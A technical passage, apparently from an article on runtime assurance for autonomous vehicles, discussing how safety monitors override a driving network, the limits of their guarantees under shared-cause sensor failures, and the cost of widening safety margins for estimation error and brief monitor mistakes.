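In simulation, a fault made the driving network overlook an obstacle in its lane, and the car crashed in all ten runs. With the laser check, it never crashed. But when the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the car finished all ten runs with the network alone and only one with the laser check, because it kept braking to a stop. The proof assumes that the laser scanner works and that obstacles stay still or move away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

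Bansal and colleagues reduced the needless stops by letting the monitor use the network's lane detection to decide which obstacles matter. The car then finished seven runs out of ten. They argue that the guarantee still holds because lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output. But both come from the same network and sensor data, so low sun could affect both. The monitor might then place an obstacle in the wrong lane and only release the throttle. The guarantee covers cases where obstacle detection fails and lane detection is correct, so it may exclude many failures with a shared cause.

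Engineers can also widen the safe envelope by a bound on the estimation error, as in the braking example. The monitor then intervenes earlier, and the bound must hold for all the state variables together. Wan and colleagues point out that 13 independent ranges, each correct 95 percent of the time, are all correct only 51 percent of the time. For Gaussian errors, getting all 13 right 95 percent of the time requires making each range almost 50 percent wider. Wider ranges can leave the system with no permitted action, as happened when the taxiing robot got stuck. Scarbro and colleagues suggest ending autonomous control at that point, which works only if a person or another system can take over.

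Switching to the fallback early lets a system tolerate brief monitor mistakes of any size. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) divides a vehicle's states into layers. In the safest layer, the monitor can misjudge the risk for two cycles before the vehicle loses its safe distance. In the next layer it can do so for one cycle, and in the layer closest to danger it must always be right.

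At 20 metres per second with ten checks a second, the car travels 2 metres during each misjudged cycle. To tolerate a brief sensor glitch of two cycles, the braking car's switching point only has to move from 43.3 to 47.3 metres. Tolerating three seconds of glare would instead add 60 metres, so the car would have to switch at 103.3 metres. In ordinary traffic, the fallback would then be driving much of the time.
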